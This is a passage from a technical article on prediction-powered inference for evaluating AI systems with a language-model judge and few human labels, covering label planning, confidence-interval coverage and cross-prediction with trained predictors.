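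The map leaves out the single-sample estimator, whose exact error has no simple formula but which beats all three in the running example.

The guesses needn't be precise. Suppose the team thinks its judge accepts 80% to 90% of good outputs and rejects 50% to 70% of bad ones. At the four corners of that range, the cross-fitted estimator has relative MSEs of 1.00, 0.89, 0.95 and 0.79. It almost breaks even in the worst case and reduces the MSE by about a fifth in the best, so the team can choose it without narrowing the range. PPI would be a poor choice for the same range because its relative MSE ranges from 0.87 to 1.60.

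The map requires a guess at the true acceptance rate, which is what the team wants to estimate. A rough guess is usually enough, because the map changes slowly with that rate and a team usually knows whether its system succeeds about half of the time or nearly always. A team that has no idea should also calculate the map for an acceptance rate of 95%, where the thresholds are much higher.

### Planning the number of labels

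After choosing an estimator, a team still has to decide how many labels to buy. Statisticians usually answer such questions with a power analysis. Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if the difference is real. A common target is 80% power for a test with a 5% false-positive rate.

Chen, Guo and Li adapted these calculations to PPI in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*. To detect a difference Δ with the usual targets, an estimate needs a standard error of at most S = Δ/(1.96 + 0.84). The first number in the brackets comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the second from the 80% power. With human labels alone the team needs σ_y²/S² of them. With a judge, Chen, Guo and Li set the variance at the best weight equal to S² and solve for n:

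n = [σ_y² − S²N + √((σ_y² − S²N)² + 4S²Nσ_y²(1 − ρ²))] / (2S²).

In the worked example, the scores have a standard deviation of 1, the difference to detect is 0.2, the correlation is 0.7 and the pool has 5,000 items. S is then about 0.071. Human labels alone would require 197 labels, PPI with a weight of 1 requires 123, and PPI with the best weight requires 102. The best weight therefore saves 48% of the labels, close to the squared correlation of 0.49. In a simulated study with 102 labels and a weight estimated from those labels, the power was 80.4%, which meets the 80% target.

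Suppose the team in the running example wants to show that its assistant's acceptance rate is above 70%, when the true rate is 80%. By this formula, the team would need 126 human labels without the judge and 84 with it. Having to estimate the weight raises the second number to 92 for the cross-fitted estimator.

Chen, Guo and Li found that replacing the best weight with an estimated one changed the power by at most 3 percentage points in their Gaussian simulations. These simulations used at least 20 labels and correlations of 0.5 to 0.9, which are well above the single-sample break-even correlation of 0.24 at 20 labels. Their result is therefore consistent with the losses that Mani and colleagues found.

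The formula was less accurate in harder cases, and least reliable with fewer than about 25 labels. With yes-or-no outcomes, 20 labels and a very accurate classifier, it overstated the power by about 10% even when the simulation used the best weight, mainly because the estimated standard error was unstable. With strongly skewed scores and few labels, the predicted power was off by up to 14 percentage points.

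Their applications to medical data show how much the savings vary:

| Quantity estimated | Squared correlation | Labels without predictions | Labels with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in shares of two pancreatic cell types | 0.98 | 785 | 306 |
| Average blood pressure | 0.26 | 187 | 142 |
| Share of skin images showing melanoma | 0.03 | 1,334 | 1,296 |

The cell-type predictor was almost perfect but saved only 61% of the labels, because the pool had just 500 cells and its sampling error limited the precision. With a very large pool, the saving would have been close to 98%.

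Melanoma is again the lopsided case, with only 1.8% of images positive. The classifier was reasonable by the usual standard for such models, ranking an image with melanoma above one without it 83% of the time. But with so few positive images, the squared correlation was only 0.03, which gives a saving of 3% if the team knows the best weight. If the predictions had been yes-or-no verdicts with the same 1.8% rate and the same correlation, having to estimate the weight would have removed more than half of the cross-fitted estimator's gain, even with nearly 1,300 labels.

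The plans also relied on large pilot samples to estimate the correlation. The blood-pressure pilot had 748 labelled people, about five times as many as the 142 in the resulting plan. A pilot that large is fine for demonstrating a formula, but a team that already had 748 labels would have little reason to collect 142 more. In practice, a team has to estimate the correlation without a large new pilot, for example by using an earlier evaluation with the same judge and a similar system.

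### Why the same labels can't choose the method

It doesn't work well to collect the 40 labels first and use the judge only if its correlation on them is above the threshold. When the true correlation is zero, the sample correlation has a standard error of 1/√(n − 1), nearly the same as the single-sample threshold of 1/√(n − 2). With 40 labels both are about 0.16. A judge exactly at break-even is only one standard error away from a useless one, so the sample correlation doesn't reliably distinguish the two.

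The check also fails in the samples where the team needs it most. Suppose the judge is useless, the data are Gaussian, and the team has 40 labels and uses the single-sample estimator only when the sample correlation is above 0.16 in absolute value. The team will discard the judge about two thirds of the time. But this removes only about a fifth of the extra error, because the team still uses the judge in the samples where chance has produced a large weight.

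A stricter cutoff of 0.32 would remove about three quarters of the damage, but it would also reject some good judges. A judge with a true correlation of 0.35 would reduce the MSE by about 9%, yet it would fail the stricter check about four times in ten.

Trying several judges makes the problem worse. If a team tests ten independent judges on the same 40 labels, and none of them is truly correlated with the human labels, the strongest sample correlation will still be stronger than 0.29 about half of the time. Mani and colleagues warn against adding every available automatic label in the belief that extra labels can't hurt. They recommend that practitioners start from what they already know or are willing to assume about the judge, and use the formulas to calculate how much it could help.

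Testing the judge on separate labels would give a reliable check, but setting those labels aside can raise the MSE of the final estimate. If a team sets aside 10 of its 40 labels and the judge fails the test, the average of the remaining 30 has an MSE one third higher than the average of all 40. With Gaussian data, skipping the test and using a useless judge in the cross-fitted estimator would have raised the MSE by only 5%.

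## Confidence intervals when labels are few

The standard 95% confidence interval for an acceptance rate is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Its nominal level is 95%, and its coverage is the share of repeated samples in which it contains the true value. The coverage is 95% if the estimate is unbiased, its errors are normally distributed and the standard error is correct. With few labels, all three conditions can fail.

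For the labels-only estimator the interval is ȳ ± 1.96σ̂_y/√n, where σ̂_y² is the sample variance of the human labels. In the running example with 40 labels, that is about ±12.4 points. For a weight λ fixed in advance and a large pool, the team replaces the unknown quantities in the variance formula with their sample versions:

V̂(λ) = (1/n) [σ̂_y² − 2λσ̂_fy + λ²σ_f²].

This is correct on average because σ̂_y² and σ̂_fy are both unbiased. PPI's interval uses λ = 1. The usual interval for PPI++ puts the estimated weight λ̂ into the same formula, as if it had been known in advance.

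### Why the single-sample interval is too narrow

The single-sample weight is λ̂ = σ̂_fy/σ_f². With this weight, the second term in the brackets becomes −2σ̂_fy²/σ_f² and the third becomes σ̂_fy²/σ_f², so

V̂(λ̂) = (1/n) [σ̂_y² − σ̂_fy²/σ_f²].

The subtracted term is a square divided by a variance, so it can't be negative, and the estimated variance never exceeds the labels-only estimate, σ̂_y²/n. Mani and colleagues prove this and point out that it holds even when the estimator's true error is larger than that of the labels alone. A small pool doesn't change this, because it only divides the subtracted term by 1 + n/N.

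A team that replaced its judge with a coin toss would still get an interval at least as narrow as the labels-only one, so a narrower interval doesn't show that the judge helped.

This is because V̂(λ) is a parabola in λ with its lowest point at λ̂, and the labels-only estimate corresponds to λ = 0 on the same parabola. PPI++ chooses the weight that minimizes the variance estimated from these particular labels, then reports that minimum as the variance of its estimate.

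We can calculate the size of the error. The average of σ̂_fy² is σ_fy² + C_n, where C_n is the average squared error of the covariance from n labels. Relative to the labels-only variance, the estimated variance is therefore on average

1 − ρ² − C_n/(σ_f²σ_y²).

With Gaussian data, the estimator's true relative MSE is the same expression with a plus sign before the last term. Estimating the covariance raises the true MSE and, on average, lowers the reported variance by the same amount. With 20 labels and a useless judge, the true relative MSE is 1.05 and the reported one averages 0.95. This gap would reduce the coverage of a 95% interval only to about 94%, but it can be much larger with a useful judge and yes-or-no labels.

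The formula can give a negative variance when the judge's verdicts vary more on the labelled answers than in the pool. Suppose that people and the judge accept the same 15 of 20 labelled answers and reject the other five. The sample variance and the sample covariance are then both 0.197, and the formula gives (0.197 − 0.227)/20, or about −0.0015.

Mani and colleagues also analyse a common alternative, the sample variance of y − λ̂f on the labelled items, which can't be negative. With a large pool, this estimate is still smaller than the labels-only estimate unless the judge's verdicts vary more than twice as much on the labelled items as in the pool. The verdicts of the judge in the running example can't vary that much when there are four or more labels.

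### Estimating the weight on the other fold

With the weight from fold A, the split-sample estimate is the average over fold B of the adjusted scores

zᵢ = yᵢ + λ̂_A(μ_f − fᵢ).

Fold B had no influence on λ̂_A, so the team can treat the weight as fixed when analyzing fold B. The sample variance of the zᵢ, divided by m = n/2, is then an unbiased estimate of the variance of their mean. If λ̂_A is a bad weight, the adjusted scores in fold B vary more and the interval gets wider. It can become wider than the labels-only interval, which is correct when the judge adds noise.

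For the cross-fitted estimator, a natural variance estimate is a quarter of the sum of the two split-sample variance estimates. On average, this equals half of MSE_split, but the true variance also includes the between-fold term. So the estimate is still slightly too small for most yes-or-no data, but it correctly includes the error from estimating the weight as an increase in variance.

For the eight labelled answers used earlier to compare the estimators, the labels-only interval is 87.5% ± 24.5 points, the single-sample interval is 89.4% ± 16.7 points, and the cross-fitted interval is 76.8% ± 24.5 points. The single-sample interval is about a third narrower than the other two, and eight answers don't justify that reduction. A separate problem is that all three intervals extend past 100%.

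In the running example with a large pool, the true relative MSE and the average of its estimate are:

| Human labels, n | Single-sample, true | Single-sample, estimated | Cross-fitted, true | Cross-fitted, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 1.22 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 40 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The single-sample estimator is more accurate in every row, but its standard error is less reliable. With 20 labels, its standard error is about 13% too small, compared with about 3% for the cross-fitted estimator. Reusing labels makes the single-sample estimate more accurate but also causes its standard error to understate the error. This affects the confidence intervals because their coverage depends on the reported standard error as well as the MSE.

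A team can take the estimate from one method and the standard error from another. In this example, using the single-sample estimate with the cross-fitted standard error would be slightly cautious, because the standard error would be about 7% too large at 20 labels and 3% too large at 40. These figures are calculated from average variances for one judge, and coverage was not measured.

### Coverage on protein and galaxy data

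Mani and colleagues measured both coverage and MSE in their experiments. On the AlphaFold data, with fewer than 50 labels, the single-sample interval was narrower than the labels-only one, but its coverage was substantially lower than that of the labels-only and cross-fitted intervals. Yet from about 10 labels onward, the single-sample estimate had a lower MSE than the labels-only estimate, so a team choosing by MSE would have preferred it despite its less reliable interval.

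Both PPI++ intervals became wider with the degraded predictions, whose correlation with the labels was 0.48. The cross-fitted interval widened enough to match the coverage of the labels-only interval, but the single-sample interval still had lower coverage. The ranking was the same on the galaxy data, with both the original and the degraded predictions.

These results support using cross-fitting to correct variance estimates that are too low. But when the labels are yes-or-no, matching the labels-only interval is a modest standard, because that interval is itself unreliable.

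### Pass rates and the normal approximation

Suppose 95% of the assistant's answers are acceptable and the team labels 20 of them. About 36% of the time, people accept all 20. The sample variance is then zero, so the normal interval runs from 100% to 100%. Any method that estimates its standard error from the spread of the labels can have this problem, with or without a judge.

The Wilson interval avoids it. Instead of estimating the standard error from the sample, it tries every possible rate θ and keeps those for which the observed rate lies within 1.96√(θ(1 − θ)/n) of θ. If people accept all 20 answers, it runs from 84% to 100%. The exact coverage of both nominal 95% intervals, using human labels alone, is:

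| True acceptance rate | Normal, 20 labels | Wilson, 20 labels | Normal, 40 labels | Wilson, 40 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92% | 96% | 90% | 93% |
| 90% | 88% | 96% | 91% | 94% |
| 95% | 64% | 92% | 87% | 95% |

When the true rate is 95% and there are 20 labels, a normal interval computed from the labels alone misses that rate more than a third of the time. This coverage shortfall is far larger than the one the plug-in variance causes in the running example. A team should therefore compare a PPI++ interval's coverage with both the nominal level and the coverage of the labels-only interval, to see how much of any shortfall PPI++ causes.

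Arawjo measured such intervals at the sizes common in small evaluations, from about 15 to 100 items, as part of the work behind evalstats, an open-source Python package for analysing AI evaluations. The simulations used twelve pass rates between 2% and 98%, with 2,000 repetitions for each setting. The average coverage of nominal 95% intervals was:

| Interval | 15 items | 50 items | 100 items | Worst single setting |
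|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 69% | 88% | 91% | 17% |
| t-based | 72% | 88% | 91% | 17% |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 69% | 88% | 91% | 17% |
| Studentized bootstrap | 60% | 77% | 88% | 17% |
| Wilson | 96% | 95% | 95% | 91% |
| Jeffreys | 96% | 95% | 95% | 89% |

A t-based interval replaces 1.96 with a larger number, such as 2.09 for 20 labels, to allow for the error in the estimated variance. This hardly helps with pass rates, because when all the labels agree, the estimated variance is zero and the interval has zero width whatever the multiplier. The bootstrap redraws items from the sample with replacement and measures how much the average changes. It also gives a zero-width interval when every item in the sample is a success, because every redraw has the same average. The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called exact, was reliable but conservative, with 97.6% coverage overall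 and intervals about 10% wider than Wilson's.

Seven of the twelve pass rates were at most 10% or at least 90%, which lowers the normal interval's average coverage. When Arawjo instead drew samples of 15 items from real benchmark results, the normal interval's coverage was 85% and Wilson's was 96%. The difference will be smaller for a system that passes about half of the time.

On simulated five-point ratings, the t-based interval had 94.5% coverage with only 15 items. Its coverage was 88% on scores between 0 and 1, which included distributions with many exact zeros or ones. Computing the t-interval on the log-odds scale and converting the limits back gave at least 95% coverage at every sample size for both ratings and scores. This method also keeps the limits within the range of the scores.

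Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate and the log-odds version for other bounded scores, and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. For comparing the pass rates of two systems on the same items, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, an adjusted normal interval for paired yes-or-no data. In simulations, its coverage was 99% with 15 items and 97% with 100, compared with 63% and 89% for the ordinary bootstrap.

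### How evalstats corrects PPI++ intervals

Wilson's formula requires a count of successes, so it can't be applied directly to a PPI++ estimate, which isn't a count. Arawjo built PPI-corrected versions of the recommended intervals and changed PPI++ in two ways.

The first change adds the uncertainty of the weight to the variance. Let r be the difference between the judge's average on the pool and on the labelled items. An error in λ̂ changes the estimate by r times that error, so evalstats adds

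r² × (estimated variance of λ̂)

before it takes the square root. It estimates the variance of λ̂ by recalculating the weight on 800 resamples of the labelled items. When the labelled items happen to resemble the pool, r is close to zero and the weight hardly matters, so the interval barely changes. When they don't, it gets wider.

For the ordinary PPI++ weight with Gaussian data, r² times the variance of λ̂ averages C_n/(nσ_f²). The plug-in variance is too small by twice that amount, so adding this correction closes about half of the gap.

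The second change moves the weight towards a target. The target is the share of the 800 resamples in which the judge earns a weight of at least 0.5, and the final weight is

λ = wλ̂ + (1 − w) × target, with w = n/(n + 20).

With 20 labels, the estimated weight λ̂ counts for half of the combined weight, and with 40 it counts for two thirds. Using the combined weight instead of λ̂ should also widen the interval, because λ̂ minimizes the estimated variance.

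Arawjo compared this method with cross-fitting. When items were labelled at random, cross-fitting kept the false-positive rate slightly closer to the intended 5%, but its intervals were wider. When the labelled items were not a random sample, cross-fitting's false-positive rate rose sharply. Cross-fitting had no advantage in power once both methods had the same false-positive rate. The choice is therefore less clear than it appears from the MSE results alone, and a team that is sure of its random sampling still has a reason to prefer cross-fitting.

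In a final test, Arawjo ran the whole package 717,600 times on simulated data, with 15 to 1,000 items, two to ten systems and all three types of score. Coverage averaged close to 95%, with and without the PPI correction. With three systems, using the judge alongside human labels raised the power to detect differences by an average of about 9 percentage points over human labels alone. Each setting had only 100 repetitions, so its coverage estimate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The test is therefore good evidence about averages but weaker evidence about any particular combination, such as 15 labels from a system that almost always succeeds.

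Arawjo also tested the PPI correction on 860 real student essays on four topics. Trained raters' scores showed no significant difference between the topics. The averaged scores of six language-model judges showed a highly significant one (p = 0.00019), although the judges had "substantial agreement" with people by the usual standard. Arawjo redrew the human-labelled sample 300 times, with 30 essays per topic each time. The PPI-corrected test found a significant difference in 15 of the 300 draws, which matches its nominal false-positive rate of 5%. All the draws came from one set of essays and one set of judge scores.

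evalstats reports no PPI results with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo advises collecting at least 30 per system. The limit of 15 is a practical cutoff, only loosely based on the simulations, so a team with 16 labels shouldn't take it as a guarantee. The package also requires at least 50 judge-scored items for the correction.

These corrections do not handle the case where the judge and people agree on every labelled item. In the running example, the judge is wrong on 14% of outputs, but it agrees with people on all of 20 labelled items about 5% of the time. Every human-minus-judge difference is then zero, so with a pool of 10,000 whose average verdict is 78%, PPI with a weight of 1 would give 78% ± 0.8 points, which excludes the true rate of 80%.

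Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to each system's labelled set, one that the judge wrongly accepts and one that it wrongly rejects, and disclosing them. The average difference stays at zero, but its variance becomes positive, and the interval widens to 78% ± 13 points. This range is much more reasonable for a judge that people have checked on only 20 answers.

*FAB-PPI* (Cortinovis and Caron, 2025) uses prior beliefs about the quality of the predictions to improve the confidence interval while keeping PPI's coverage guarantees.

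## When the predictor is trained on the same labels

The methods so far assume a judge that was fixed before anyone looked at the labels. Sometimes no usable judge exists, or the available one agrees too weakly with human labels, so the team has to use human labels to train or adjust a predictor. The same few dozen labels are then also needed to correct the predictor's average. The team again has to choose between splitting and cross-fitting, but learning a whole model from a few labels is much harder than learning a single weight.

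Training includes more than fitting a model. A team that rewrites its grading prompt until the judge's verdicts match its 40 labels has also trained the judge on those labels.

### What recalibration can gain

Recalibrating a judge means replacing each score F with a function g(F) learned from human labels. PPI is unbiased for any g fixed in advance. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* explains that the best choice of g(F) is the average human label among outputs with that score. PPI++ with the best weight already fits a straight line to these averages. A yes-or-no judge has only two averages, so the line fits them exactly and recalibrating the verdicts gains nothing more.

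A judge with finer scores can leave more to gain. Suppose a judge gives scores from 1 to 5, all equally common, and people accept the following shares:

| Judge's score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share people accept | 20% | 90% | 95% | 97% | 98% |

The overall acceptance rate is 80%. The squared correlation between score and label is 0.33, so the best weight gives a relative MSE of 0.67. Most of the information is in the step from a score of 1 to a score of 2, which a straight line fits badly. If the team replaced each score with the acceptance rate below it, the new predictions would explain 57% of the variance in the labels, and the relative MSE would fall to 0.43.

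A trained predictor can also use information the judge ignored. For example, if the judge scores long answers too high, a model given both the score and the length can learn to correct the error.

### PPI with a held-out training part

The simplest safe method sets some labels aside for training. Write x for everything the predictor sees about an output, such as the question, the answer and the judge's score. The team trains a predictor f on n_tr of its labels and uses only the others for the correction:

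θ̂_held = (average of f(x) over the pool) + (average of y − f(x) over the other n − n_tr labelled items).

The split-sample estimator is unbiased because, with the training labels held fixed, the predictor is a fixed judge for the other items, and PPI is unbiased with any fixed judge. This is true for any set of training labels, so it is also true on average over them. For the same reason, the exact error formulas for PPI++ still apply when the training labels are held fixed, with n − n_tr labels in place of n.

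With a large pool and a known best weight, a team that uses a share h of its labels for training has a relative MSE of (1 − ρ²)/(1 − h). This is below 1 only if the new predictor explains a larger share of the label variance than the share of labels used to train it. If the team already has a judge, the new predictor has to explain more than that, because it must also improve on the judge. In the running example the judge's squared correlation is 0.34, and using 10 of 40 labels to improve the judge lowers the MSE only if the squared correlation rises above 0.50.

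### Cross-prediction

*Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* avoids giving up the training labels. The procedure is:

1. Divide the labelled items at random into K equal folds.
2. For each fold k, train a model f₍₋ₖ₎ on all the labels outside that fold.
3. Average the predictions of all K models over the pool.
4. Add the average human-minus-prediction difference over all n labelled items, using for each item the model that did not see it.

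As a formula,

θ̂_CP = (average over the pool of [f₍₋₁₎(x) + … + f₍₋K₎(x)]/K) + (average over all n labelled items of yᵢ − f₍₋ₖ₎(xᵢ)),

where k is the fold that contains item i. With 40 labels and ten folds, each model trains on 36 labels, and all 40 labels enter the correction.

The proof of unbiasedness regroups the terms by fold. Because the folds are equal in size, θ̂_CP is the average of K estimates, and the k-th of these is

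(average of f₍₋ₖ₎(x) over the pool) + (average of y − f₍₋ₖ₎(x) over fold k).

For each fold k, cross-fitting applies PPI using the labels in that fold and a predictor trained on the labels outside it. Each of the K estimates is therefore unbiased, and so is their average.

The argument requires scoring the pool and the labelled items with the same K models. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (Lee and Kim, 2026) also allows a single model trained on all n labels to score the pool, which saves computation but can introduce a small bias. For example, a crude predictor might give every output the same score, equal to the number of accepted training items divided by the number of training items plus four. If θ is 0.8, this score averages 0.720 with 36 training labels and 0.727 with 40. Using the 40-label model on the pool and the 36-label models on the labelled items therefore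 makes the estimate too high by 0.7 percentage points on average. This bias shrinks as the number of labels grows.

### Training without folds

A flexible model trained on all the labels can memorise them. If the same labels are then used to correct its predictions, every human-minus-prediction difference is zero. The correction is therefore also zero, and the usual interval shrinks to the sampling error of the pool.

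Lee and Kim simulated a milder version of this. Each item had one numerical feature, and its label was a complicated function of that feature plus noise. They labelled 50 of 500 items and estimated the function with kernel ridge regression, a flexible smoothing method. Over 10,000 repetitions, nominal 95% intervals from a model without folds had 58% coverage for one function and 42% for another. With five folds, coverage was 92% and 91%.

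The estimates were about equally accurate with and without folds, with root mean-squared errors of 0.56 and 0.55 for the first curve and 0.51 and 0.52 for the second. So in this simulation the folds mainly corrected the interval, as they did when the team estimated only a weight. Lee and Kim also derive a corrected variance for the model without folds, which raised coverage to about 91% for both curves. The correction has to be derived separately for each type of model, so it is not available for most models a team would want to train.

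### The stability condition for intervals

The variance of θ̂_CP is hard to calculate because each labelled item corrects one model and helps to train the other K − 1. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* gets a normal approximation by assuming that the predictions are stable. Let f̄ be the predictor one would get by training on many independent sets of n − n/K labels and averaging the results. Roughly, stability means that as n grows,

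K × Var(f₍₋ₖ₎(x) − f̄(x)) → 0,

where the variance is over new outputs x, with the trained model held fixed. In other words, training again on fresh labels should eventually give almost the same predictions, apart from a constant shift, which cancels in the correction anyway. The predictions do not have to be accurate. A model that reliably settles on the wrong answer satisfies the condition.

With ten folds, the variance only has to go to zero, however slowly. With leave-one-out, K equals n, so the variance has to shrink faster than 1/n. Even a fitted straight line doesn't meet this condition, because its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The condition is sufficient, not necessary, so leave-one-out intervals may still be valid. Still, the stricter requirement is a reason to keep the number of folds small and fixed when training a model.

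If the predictions are stable, the K models behave like the single fixed predictor f̄, and

Var(θ̂_CP) ≈ Var(Y − f̄)/n + Var(f̄)/N.

Zrnic and Candès estimate the first term by training extra models on random subsets of n − n/K labels and collecting the human-minus-prediction differences on the labels each subset leaves out. Their simulations used 30 extra models per interval, which takes little compute for a small regression but a lot for a fine-tuned language model. They acknowledge that stability is difficult to verify for complex models, so the support for these intervals comes partly from experiments.

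### Deforestation in the Amazon

One of those experiments estimates the share of the Amazon rainforest lost between 2000 and 2015. Trusted labels come from field visits to particular parcels of land, while satellite images cover the whole forest. In each of 100 random splits of the 3,192 labelled parcels, Zrnic and Candès kept the labels of 319, 638 or 957 and treated the others as unlabelled.

The experiment used gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, to adjust an existing predictor of forest cover. Cross-prediction used ten folds, while the held-out version trained on a tenth of the labels and used the rest for the correction. Averaged over 100 splits, cross-prediction gave narrower intervals than either the held-out version or the labels alone. Its nominal 90% intervals had measured coverage near 90%, but with only 100 splits that measurement has a standard error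 of 3 percentage points.

The intervals also moved around less from one split to the next. With 319 labels, the standard deviations of their limits, in percentage points, were:

| Method | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-prediction | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Labels only | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| PPI with a held-out training part | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Cross-prediction reduced the variability by about a fifth. If most of that variability comes from the estimate rather than the interval's width, this corresponds to a relative MSE of a little under two thirds. The held-out version was no less variable than using the labels alone, but its model was trained on only about 32 labels, compared with about 287 for each cross-prediction model. The experiment therefore shows only that cross-prediction beats this particular split, and a split with more training labels might have done better.

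Results on larger datasets were similar. With 10,000 labelled galaxy images and three folds, cross-prediction again reduced the variability by about a fifth. In an income survey with about 37,800 labels, the held-out version gave wider intervals than using the labels alone, and cross-prediction gave the narrowest of the three.

### The best possible predictor in large samples

The best predictor for PPI is the average human label given everything the predictor can see, m(x) = E[Y | x]. A trained predictor is consistent if its average squared distance from m(x) goes to zero as labels accumulate. Lee and Kim prove that cross-prediction with a consistent predictor has, in the limit, the variance

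Var(Y − m(x))/n + Var(m(x))/N,

and that no other well-behaved estimator can do better in the limit. The predictor may converge as slowly as it likes, whereas similar results in causal inference usually require a minimum speed.

When the number of folds is fixed and the scores are bounded, Lee and Kim's consistency assumption is stronger than stability, although they describe their assumptions as milder, because a predictor that converges to the right answer must also become stable. Stability is enough for a valid interval, and consistency also makes the interval as narrow as possible.

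A predictor on the wrong scale needs a further adjustment. Lee and Kim (2026), in *MEC*, reweight the labelled items so that their weighted average prediction matches the pool's. In the earlier sample, the judge accepts 29 of 40 labelled answers but 78% of the pool, so each accepted answer would get a weight of about 1.08 and each rejected one 0.80. The prediction terms then cancel, and the estimate is the weighted average of the human labels. Doubling every prediction or adding ten points to it would not change the estimate. Lee and Kim show that, for one version of the weights, the method is equivalent to PPI++ in large samples.

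### What training error costs

For finite samples, Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, prove an upper bound on the error. With a large pool it becomes

MSE ≤ (σ_ε² + K r)/n,

where σ_ε² is the variance in the labels that even the best predictor m(x) can't explain, and r is the trained predictor's average squared distance from m(x). The factor K allows for the worst case, in which the errors of all K models push the estimate in the same direction. If those errors are unrelated, K drops out, and the relative MSE is about

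(σ_ε² + r)/σ_y².

The numerator is the trained model's average squared error on new outputs, and the denominator is the average squared error from always guessing the true average. So cross-prediction helps roughly when a model trained on n − n/K labels predicts new labels better than always guessing that average.

The judge with five scores passes this test easily because the team has to learn only five acceptance rates. With 40 labels and ten folds, the team estimates each rate from about seven labels. By a rough calculation, errors in these rates raise the relative MSE from 0.43 to about 0.49, well below the 0.67 that PPI++ could reach with the original scores and a perfect weight.

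The curves in Lee and Kim's simulation are much harder to learn. The table converts their results for a population of 500 items into relative MSEs:

| Human labels | First curve, known | First curve, cross-prediction | Second curve, known | Second curve, cross-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 4.94 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 2.07 |
| 200 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 1.08 |
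| 250 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 1.01 |

(The values for known curves rise with n because the population stays at 500, so the labels alone already cover more and more of it.)

With 50 labels, training the predictor eliminated nearly all of the possible gain on the first curve and made the estimate nearly five times worse on the second. On the second curve, with a population of 2,000, cross-prediction was still slightly worse than the labels alone at 200 labels, but better at 400. The paper's own results contradict the claim in its summary that cross-prediction beat the labels-only estimator in every scenario. These curves have many sharp bumps, and the simulation used a single smoothing setting and a weight of 1, so a simpler model or a smaller weight would probably have reduced the loss of accuracy.

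Zrnic and Candès ran a simulation with simpler data and 100 labels. The label depended on two features in a straight-line way, plus noise, and the model was again gradient-boosted trees. They varied how much of the label's variance the features explained. The standard deviations of the interval's lower limit were:

| Variance the features explain | Cross-prediction | Labels only | Held-out half |
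|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

When the features explained half of the variance, a perfect predictor would have halved the MSE, but cross-prediction barely improved on using the labels alone. With useless features, the lower limit of the cross-prediction interval varied 27% more than that of the labels-only interval, which suggests an MSE about 60% higher. A fixed but useless judge raises the MSE of the cross-fitted estimator by only 2% with 100 labels.

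### Adding a weight after training

Much of this loss comes from giving the trained predictions a weight of 1. Training errors act like noise added to m(x), and noisier predictions should get less weight. If the training errors are unrelated to m(x) and the pool is large, the best weight is about V/(V + r), where V is the variance of m(x). For example, if m(x) explains half of the label variance and r equals V, cross-prediction doesn't reduce the MSE at a weight of 1 but reduces it by about 25% at a weight of one half, ignoring the error from estimating that weight.

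If the predictor is well trained, r is small and the best weight is close to 1, so estimating the weight makes little difference. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, found this in simulated online experiments, where a company estimates the effect of a change on a slow outcome, such as purchases within two weeks, by predicting that outcome from a fast one, such as website visits. Chen compared cross-prediction with PPI++ using out-of-fold scores, meaning that the model scoring an item was not trained on that item's label. In four scenarios, the two methods' root mean-squared errors differed by at most 1.2%.

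The result provides little evidence about small evaluations. Each simulated experiment had 10,000 users, 2,000 of them labeled, and the model had four coefficients to learn. With 500 labels per coefficient, training error is negligible. Chen also estimated the difference between two groups of users rather than a single average.

In Chen's study, each fold contains both labelled and unlabelled users, so the number of labels varies from fold to fold. The correction therefore averages zero within each fold but not exactly over all of them, and Chen claims validity only for large samples. A team that wants exact unbiasedness should use equal-sized folds of labelled items, score the whole pool with every model, and avoid setting the weight from the same labels used for the correction.

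### Adapting an existing predictor

A team that already has a reasonable predictor can reduce training by learning only that predictor's errors. Vadlamani and colleagues start from a predictor built for a different population. They use the labels outside each fold to learn a correction, which predicts the human label minus the original prediction, and add it to that prediction. They mostly fit the correction with the lasso, a form of linear regression that sets most coefficients to zero.

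One version gives the adapted predictor a single weight. Another, the joint version, gives separate weights to the original prediction and to the learned correction, so the estimator can fall back on the original predictor if the correction turns out to be useless. In the limit, the joint version is at least as accurate as the labels alone, PPI++ with the original predictor, and PPI++ with the adapted one. These are some of the relative MSEs:

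| Quantity estimated | Labels | PPI++, original predictor | Adapted, one weight | Adapted, two weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average income (Census) | 200 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Average effect of protein mutations (ProteinGym) | 500 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Average hourly bicycle rentals | 100 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Share of tissue images with tumours | 100 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Rankings of chatbots (Chatbot Arena) | 500 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.97 |

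On the Census data, nearly all of the gain comes from the original predictor, and adapting it removes only another 3% of the labels-only MSE. On ProteinGym, adapting matters more, and with 500 labels it raises the effective sample size from about 720 to 820. As the number of labels on ProteinGym increases from 200 to 500, the relative MSE of PPI++ with the original predictor stays between 0.70 and 0.74, while the adapted versions keep improving because they have more labels to train on.

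Adapting helped most where the original predictor's errors followed a pattern. The bicycle model was trained on rentals from 2011 and predicted an average of 150 per hour for 2012, when the true average was 235. PPI removes a constant error even without adapting the predictor, but these errors also varied with the weather and the calendar. Learning that pattern roughly halved the variance of the differences between human labels and predictions. The tumour detector was used at hospitals that stain their samples differently, where its accuracy fell from 97% to 79% and 67%.

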